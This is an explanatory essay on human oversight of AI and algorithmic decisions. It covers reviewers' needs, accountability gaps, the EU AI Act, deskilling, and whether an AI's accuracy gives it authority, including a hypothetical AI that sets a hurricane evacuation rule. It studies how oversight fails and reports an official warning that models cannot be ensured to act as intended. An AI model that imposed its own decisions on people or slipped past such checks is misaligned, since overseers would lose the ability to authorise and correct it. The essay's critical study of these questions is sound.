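A person who approves an AI agent's requests provides a real check only if she has time to look into them, information that doesn't come from the agent, the competence to interpret it and the freedom to refuse. Each is of little use without the others. An extra hour won't help if all she can read is the agent's own summary, and the staff who reviewed the Minab school before the war had time but relied on an outdated database. Stanislav Petrov had some of each: a few minutes, reports from radar operators, knowledge of how new the satellite system was,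 and a post in which he could call the alarm false.

A reviewer can have the power to reject a recommendation and still have good reason never to use it. Suppose the hospital would sack the manager for ignoring a real attack but wouldn't blame her for a needless shutdown. The safe choice for her is to approve the shutdown, whether she thinks the alert is 70 per cent likely to be false or 95 per cent.

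### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws assume that having a human in the loop is enough. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green thinks none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

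An agency can evade a rule against solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if people overrule the algorithm in the right cases, and Green cites evidence that they usually don't. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled advice to release defendants, which raised detention rates. None of the policies defines "meaningful" input. The usual aids are explanations, which can increase trust in wrong advice, and training, which reduces automation bias without removing it.

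Part of the problem is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing, which is useful only if the score can change a sentence, but it upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that it would have been the same without the score.

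Green's most serious charge is that oversight rules can do harm, because they let an agency adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust on its own by promising that staff will correct it.

Some evidence suggests that people can catch an algorithm's errors. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, who studied the case in 2020, found that staff were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong. Besides the score, staff had independent information from the caller's account and the family's records.

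Accuracy can also be the wrong measure, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overrules a program 20 times in 1,000 cases and catches only one of its mistakes, so the total number of mistakes rises by 19. If those 20 each delayed a laptop repair, and the one she caught would have cut off a hospital's access to its records, she has prevented more harm than she caused. This is the best reason to keep a reviewer who is less accurate than the program, but it holds only if she catches the disastrous mistakes.

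Johann Laux (2023) accepts that reviewers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to allow for this, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long anyone holds the job. Green would also keep human review, but before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, then get public approval. The agency should bear the burden of proof because it chose the algorithm and has the records.

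*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests of oversight that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has a stop button. An employer can test whether she would press it by planting mistakes, as airports do when software adds fake images of weapons to luggage scans. If a hospital sent its managers 30 false requests over a year and they refused 24, they would have caught 80 per cent, but their true rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent. The false requests would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, and approving one would have to have no real effect.

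### Who should answer for an error?

Suppose the manager approves the shutdown, but there was no attack, and a nurse who can't see an allergy record gives a patient the wrong drug. It isn't obvious who is to blame.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict, so there may be nobody to fairly blame for the harm it causes. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, if such a weapon kills civilians, it can be unfair to blame programmers who warned that it might go wrong, or a commander who didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

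The gap is narrower than this suggests. A commander who knows that a weapon picks the wrong target in 2 per cent of attacks can't foresee which attacks will go wrong, but he can foresee about ten mistakes in 500 attacks. He is responsible for taking that risk, as a haulage company is for sending out lorries with worn brakes. Sparrow could reply that taking a risk is different from choosing to kill a particular civilian, but that distinction applies equally to a commander who orders artillery fire. A gap remains if careful testing gave no hint of the defect, though the law can still make the owner pay compensation without finding anyone at fault.

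Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to prevent such gaps with their account of "meaningful human control", in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

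Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. A ship's defensive gun could meet both if it holds fire near civilian aircraft and the captain who switches it on understands its limits. A list of targets that an officer signs without reading could fail both. On this account, the people who understood the hospital's agent and chose to use it should answer for the patient's injury. If nobody understood it, the hospital's leaders should answer for switching it on. The conditions are more useful for designing a system than for judging one afterwards, because they don't specify how responsive a system must be or how much its users must understand.

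In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish describes how the person nearest to a failure often takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

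The person nearest an accident can still be partly at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety practices and found that its software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Elish's argument implies that even when the driver is at fault, investigators should also look at who designed a job in which a person had to watch a screen for hours and then react within seconds.

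A fair rule would hold reviewers responsible for mistakes they had the means to catch, and hold whoever denied them those means responsible for the rest. The manager who woke at 3 a.m. had no independent information and a strong incentive to approve, so most of the blame belongs to the executives who set up the process. The developer shares the blame if it knew that the agent often mistook harmless activity for attacks and didn't tell the hospital. The manager would deserve much more of the blame if she had ignored evidence that there was no attack.

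### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *AI Act* requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, exam scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. The table compares what a reviewer needs with the current wording of *Article 14*, on how developers must build these systems, and *Article 26*, on how organisations must use them.

| What a reviewer needs | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
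|---|---|---|
| Time | Oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and use | How long a review should take |
| Independent information | Reviewers can interpret the output and detect malfunctions | Whether they have any source besides the system |
| Competence | Organisations choose reviewers with the necessary competence and training | How many mistakes reviewers should catch |
| Freedom to refuse | Reviewers can override or stop the system and have the authority to do so | What happens to a reviewer whose refusal turns out to be wrong |

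The Act is strictest about identifying people remotely, for example by facial recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The Act also requires developers to help reviewers "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, given Green's evidence that the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

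None of this is in force yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for uses such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a deadline of August 2030 for some systems intended for public authorities.

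The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies this exemption on the grounds that national security is a matter for member states and that international law already governs defence. International law does govern military targeting, but it has no equivalent of Article 14. The exemption's boundary is also unclear, since national security is hard to separate from public security, as Verfassungsblog notes. A program that helps police look for terrorists could arguably serve either purpose.

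Even after 2027, the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act will cover little of the AI that forecasts storms, chooses targets or defends networks. Hurricane models are not on the list of high-risk uses, and under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cyber security do not count as safety components of infrastructure. Article 14 would matter more for a program that controlled a power grid's safety systems.

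### Do people lose the ability to check?

A reviewer who is competent when an AI system is introduced may not stay competent. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 began using AI to highlight possible growths. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

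The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. The difference was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and thought overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

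The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but that adjustment can't rule out the effect of unrecorded differences.

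Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. The doctors may instead have been paying less attention because they had got used to the AI's prompts, which would still harm patients but would be easier to reverse. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) they found hardly changed.

A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

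| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors appear to have improved, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The doctors with the lowest detection rates had done few of the later examinations. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than before and three less often. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because it is compatible with a fall in the experienced group's detection rate from 28 to about 23 per cent.

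The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones that inattentive doctors miss.

Other research is mixed or small. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved over those years for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations, but it included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study,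 which it describes as hypothesis-generating. That study is therefore a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but not to withdraw the AI.

### What pilots forget

In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The study compared existing groups, but its results fit the idea that skills fade without use.

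*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) describes a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. A person supervising a machine needs these abilities. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks, which suggests that staying involved matters as well as practising.

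The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how badly a handover can go. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put a flyable aircraft into a stall and never recovered. All 228 people on board died. But airline flying became much safer as automation spread, so the benefits may have outweighed the loss of some manual skill. Airlines can reduce that loss by training pilots for such failures in simulators.

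### Which skills are worth keeping?

In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate measurement of hospital performance with and without AI. The pilots' results make it plausible that practice would help, but researchers still need to test it on doctors.

If an AI helps doctors find adenomas, switching it off so that a doctor can practise on real patients means missing some. Suppose she finds adenomas in 30 per cent of patients with the AI, in 28 per cent without it if she stays in practice, and in 22 per cent without it if she doesn't. She examines 1,000 patients a year, and the AI is out of order for 40 of them. Switching it off for another 100 patients means missing adenomas in about two of them. Staying in practice lets her find adenomas in about 2.4 more of the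 40 patients she sees during breakdowns, which is only slightly more than she misses by practising. If the AI failed for only ten patients a year, practising on a simulator would be better. However, this calculation leaves out the value of her skill on ordinary days, when she may notice a growth that the AI has missed.

Some loss of skill is harmless. When a machine does one part of a job reliably, people may practise that part less and give their attention to other parts, which Van de Sande and colleagues call "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths, for example, might take more care to bring the whole bowel lining into view. This is sensible if the other parts improve. There was no sign of such improvement in the Polish clinics, where doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no more than before they had it.

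A skill is worth keeping if the machine that replaces it might fail just when people most need the machine, or if people need the skill to notice that the machine is wrong. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, after satellite navigation made the skill seem unnecessary. It brought the training back within about a decade, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. By contrast, hardly anyone needs to extract square roots by hand, because calculators rarely fail and another one is always nearby.

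Forecasters can forget how to draw a weather map by hand, but they still need to be able to recognise an implausible storm track. Military analysts need to keep reading satellite images themselves, because an enemy will try to fool the software. Hospital staff need to practise working from paper records, because the defensive agent may stop working on the same night that an attacker disables the network.

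## Does being right give an AI the authority to decide?

Suppose a coastal county's staff can still read a storm track and tell when an AI has made a mistake. Even then, someone has to decide who leaves home and when, and being good at that decision isn't the same as having the right to make it. Philosophers use "legitimacy" to mean the right to make decisions that bind others.

Imagine that the county has four districts with 20,000 residents each. When a severe hurricane approaches, the county now orders everyone out at once, traffic jams at the only bridge, and about 10 people die in each district. An AI proposes a rule that three inland districts leave first while the harbour district waits, because harbour traffic blocks the bridge. Expected deaths fall to 4 in each inland district but rise to 16 in the harbour district. The total drops from 40 to 28, while a harbour resident's risk of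 death rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,250. If all these figures are right, may the AI impose its rule?

### Estlund's question

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) grants that political questions have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others. But he denies that their knowledge gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation you need, but the right to perform it comes mainly from your consent.

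Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another test for political power. He thinks its justification must be acceptable to people with a wide range of views, including many mistaken ones but not crazy or vicious ones. For example, he argues in Cato Unbound (2006) that Catholics would have no right to rule even if they were correct about what the law should be, because other people could reasonably doubt that they were. The same objection applies to economists.

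An AI with a public record has one advantage over a pope, which is that people can check its forecasts. A harbour resident can compare hundreds of them with what the storms did, and she may have no reasonable way to deny that the AI forecasts well. But no record could show that it is right to accept 6 more deaths in the harbour to prevent 18 inland. The rule contains a value judgement, as a warning threshold or a discount rate does, so she can believe every figure and still think that nobody should raise one district's risk to lower the others'.

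She may also suspect a hidden bias. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund considers John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that education helps people govern well, but argues that the educated might share a prejudice that cancels the benefit, and that others can reasonably suspect this without proving it. An AI trained mostly on evacuations of wealthy suburbs might similarly plan as if every household had a car. Testers can check for a bias like this only if someone has thought of it.

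Estlund still thinks accuracy matters. If fairness were enough, the county could choose its rule by tossing a coin. He argues that democratic decisions bind people much as a jury's verdict binds a jailer. The jailer must carry out even a wrong verdict, partly because trials are a fairly good way to find out who is guilty. Similarly, the elected council would have the authority to reject the AI's rule, even though doing so might be a fatal mistake. That authority would be much weaker if the council refused to look at forecasts at all, since its method would then be little better than tossing a coin.

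The philosopher Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's test would rule out democracy too, along with every other plausible system. Someone who reasonably fears ignorant voters may reject majority rule. Estlund can reply that equal votes don't require anyone to accept that someone else is wiser. This is an advantage over rule by experts, but it won't reassure someone who fears that her neighbours know too little.

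### Could better results justify it?

Jason Brennan, another philosopher, would start from the 12 lives. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?*, an extract from a draft of his book *Against Democracy*, he argues that the choice between democracy and "epistocracy", the rule of the knowledgeable, depends on which works better in practice. His options include extra votes for well-informed citizens and an expert body that can veto laws but not make them. He doesn't want a philosopher king. He thinks some form of epistocracy would probably do better than democracy, but admits nobody has tried the most promising forms.

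Brennan agrees with Estlund that knowledge doesn't make anyone boss. His sister-in-law is a dietitian who knows what he should eat, but she has no right to force him to eat it. He argues that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses either, and that everyone else deserves protection from them. An inland resident could therefore ask why the council is allowed to keep a plan that kills 12 more people. If its members never read the evidence, she has a serious complaint.

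But the complaint does more to limit the council's power than to justify the AI's, and Brennan concedes that his principle leaves open what, if anything, justifies political power. Giving the AI a veto wouldn't avoid the problem either, because if it could block every plan except its own, the county would keep the old rule and its 40 deaths until the council gave in.

Which results are better also depends on how we measure them. Suppose a third plan would cause 10 deaths in the harbour and 7 in each inland district, or 31 in all. It raises nobody's risk, but it would cause three more deaths than the AI's rule. Someone who counts only total deaths will prefer the AI's rule, and someone who cares most about the worst-off district will prefer the third plan. Anyone who says the AI gets "better results" has already chosen between these measures, and residents can ask who gave that person the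 right to choose.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) adds that experts who make the best choice from one list might still do worse than other people choosing from a better list. For example, harbour residents who helped to write the plan might offer their boats or agree to leave a day early. If the county ordered them to wait, many might drive to the bridge anyway, and the AI's figure of 28 deaths assumes they wait.

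### Do people have to understand the rule?

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher adapts Estlund's argument to machines. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms organise the information and limit what people can do, even if officials remain formally in charge. He argues that decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on complex algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts goods wherever there is space. The workers know why the system exists but can't find anything without it.

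Danaher thinks that if the state is going to compel citizens, they must be able to examine the factors behind its decision. Telling them that a program minimises deaths isn't enough. He doesn't want to abandon algorithms, which can catch tax evaders and may be less biased than officials. But he is fairly pessimistic, and doubts that human review solves the problem. Reviewers may be unable to follow the system, and if only specialists can follow it, they will rule in place of the algorithm.

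The evacuation rule does better on Danaher's test than many AI decisions would. Residents can understand "inland first, harbour six hours later" and argue about the bridge, even if none of them can follow a neural network. If the AI instead sent each household its own departure time during the storm, nobody could tell why one street had to wait, and his objection would be much stronger.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This seems right for a program that sorts the county's mail. This condition makes less difference in the evacuation, because a family that can't find out why it has to wait can't tell whether the county has violated its rights.

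In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar (2022) argues that people need to know what power is for, how the powerful use it, and who has the right to use it. Using power for good ends doesn't make up for using it improperly or without the right to do so, which is why people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Proper use requires limits, public rules, consistent treatment and some way to challenge or replace those in charge. The right to govern comes from democratic authorisation.

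People must also be able to check that these conditions hold. Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 litter wardens by a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record. None of the wardens can prove their position, so he thinks the town has failed to give them any authority. An explanation has to let a reasonably competent citizen see which rule applied, what evidence supported it and who approved it, but it doesn't have to cover the inner workings of a model. Australia's Robodebt system would have failed this test. It sent out thousands of demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, estimating the debts by averaging people's incomes, a method with no basis in law.

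Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. He replies that trials can test a treatment, that patients have reason to trust their doctors, and that doctor and patient want the same thing. Forecasters can test hurricane forecasts too. But with the evacuation rule, what is good for the inland districts is bad for the harbour, so harbour residents have more reason to demand an explanation of the rule than of the forecast.

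Some political theorists build on Thomas Christiano's idea that citizens must be able to see that the state treats them as equals. They want officials' decisions to serve the aims of elected lawmakers and to rest on reasons that the people affected can find out. The reasons must also concern the case at hand. That requirement is hard to meet with machine learning, which assesses a case by its resemblance to others. It would be wrong, for example, to fine a driver for speeding because people with similar cars often speed. The objection is weaker against a rule for a whole district, such as an evacuation plan, because any such rule has to generalise.

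These theorists would still let an agency use an opaque system if the agency gives public reasons for adopting it and people, not another algorithm, hear the appeals.

### The comparison with central banks

Elected governments already give power to experts whom voters can't remove. The Bank of England, for example, sets interest rates, and its decisions can cause a family to lose its home. The table compares the conditions on the Bank's power with those a council could attach to the AI's rule.

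| Condition | Bank of England | AI-set evacuation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The government sets a 2 per cent inflation target, and the Bank chooses the interest rate | The council could set the aim and cap the risk to any district |
| Reasons | The Bank publishes minutes, and its governor writes an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point | The county could publish the rule, the simulations and the later results |
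| Appeal | Borrowers can't appeal against a rate, but members of Parliament question the Bank's officials in public | A panel of people could hear objections before the hurricane season |
| Removal | Rate-setters serve fixed terms, and Parliament can change the Bank's powers | The council could drop the rule, provided it still had a workable plan of its own |

The mandate is the hardest condition to meet for an AI that acts by itself. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. A council that adopts a fixed rule avoids much of this difficulty, because it can read, test and vote on the rule in advance, and the rule will be the same when the storm arrives.

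Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in his book *Unelected Power* (2018) that independent agencies shouldn't make big choices about who gains and who loses. The distinction isn't sharp, since independent central banks move money between savers and borrowers when they set interest rates. But choosing which district faces more danger is clearly a decision for elected officials. The council should therefore decide whether to accept 16 deaths in the harbour, and the AI can work out the best timetable within that decision. Once the council has approved the timetable, a program could send out the orders, much as Niger's flood fund releases money when the river reaches an agreed level.

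A central banker who misses the target year after year may lose her reputation and her job, which gives her a reason to be careful. Nobody can punish a program, so the blame has to fall on the people who built, bought or approved it.

Those people can have a lot of power. Lazar's example is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The head of the company behind it could influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. The county's supplier could likewise change the order of evacuation by updating its model. The contract should prevent this by requiring a new council vote before any change to the approved version.

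### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an AI company and an elected government openly disagreed about who should set limits on the military use of AI. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

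Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

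A strong democratic argument supports the Pentagon's position. Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how to defend the country, and nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If the law permits a weapon, a company that forbids it replaces the public's judgement with its own. Knowing more about the model doesn't entitle the company to decide, since that is the inference Estlund rejects. A supplier of software may also have more power than a supplier of artillery shells, because the buyer could come to depend on a system that only the supplier can change.

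In Anthropic's defence, refusing to sell something isn't the same as governing, since the Pentagon could buy another company's model or build its own. Requiring only that uses be lawful may also be a weak limit. Lawmakers wrote many of the rules on surveillance before software could search millions of people's records cheaply, and the government often interprets those rules in secret. A company's refusal may be one of the few checks on a use that voters would reject if they knew about it. If the government can punish a supplier for insisting on limits, other suppliers will be less likely to ask for any.

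Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two legal designations, and the courts have ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by a 2018 law on government purchasing.

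The September ruling supports the Pentagon's restrictions on Claude, in its own systems and in contractors' work for it. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further challenge. But a ruling on whom the Pentagon may exclude doesn't determine who ought to limit military AI. Both sides were trying to settle that question through a contract, which no voter had approved and a later contract could change. Congress could settle it with more authority by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Those limits would bind every supplier and every administration until Congress changed them, and a company that wanted stricter limits could still decline to sell.

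### What the public accepts

In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) points out that legitimacy can mean either that people accept a power or that they ought to accept it. Surveys measure only acceptance, and their results depend heavily on what the AI would do.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about three-quarters of Americans wanted AI to play some role in forecasting the weather, but most wanted it to play no role in deciding how to govern the country. This is close to the distinction between believing an AI and letting it rule. A 2021 survey by Spain's IE University seems to conflict with this result, since 51 per cent of Europeans and 66 per cent of Spaniards supported replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm, while 69 per cent of Britons were opposed. But the proposal would have removed politicians as well as brought in AI, so some people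 may have supported it because they were unhappy with politicians.

People seem more willing to accept AI that works alongside elected institutions than AI that decides alone. Starke and Lünich tested this in a 2020 experiment with 572 people in Germany, who read about different ways for the European Union to set its budget. Participants considered decisions by AI alone the least legitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decisions by politicians and AI about as highly as those of the present system, but thought the present system gave citizens more say.

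About six in ten people across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons in an Ipsos poll published in 2021, but that opposition may not be firm. In a 2016 study of Americans, Michael Horowitz found that support rose when such weapons would protect US troops or when other countries were developing them. These surveys predate the systems now in use. People with minutes to escape a flood may also care less about who ordered the evacuation than people answering a questionnaire do.

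Even a large majority in a poll wouldn't give the county's AI any authority, because polls don't bind anyone and respondents haven't heard the harbour's objections. The council could still use a poll to find out whether residents will ignore an order they believe came from a machine.

### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon reach a "dangerous tipping point" at which it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the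 compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

Agreement will be difficult. Hours before Burnham proposed global standards at the United Nations in September, President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If the AI Security Institute is right that nobody can ensure a model acts as intended, a country could also sign the compact in good faith and still break it by losing control of a system.

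Burnham's principle is a sensible minimum, because people can't authorise, correct or remove a system they don't control. But it doesn't determine which people should be in control. Anthropic and the Pentagon both wanted humans to set the limits on Claude, but disagreed about which humans. Some G20 governments hold no free national elections, so human control of AI there could mean control by a few officials whom nobody can vote out. A compact would come closer to what Estlund and Lazar ask for if it required each government to name who may overrule an AI and to give the public a way to challenge that person's decisions.
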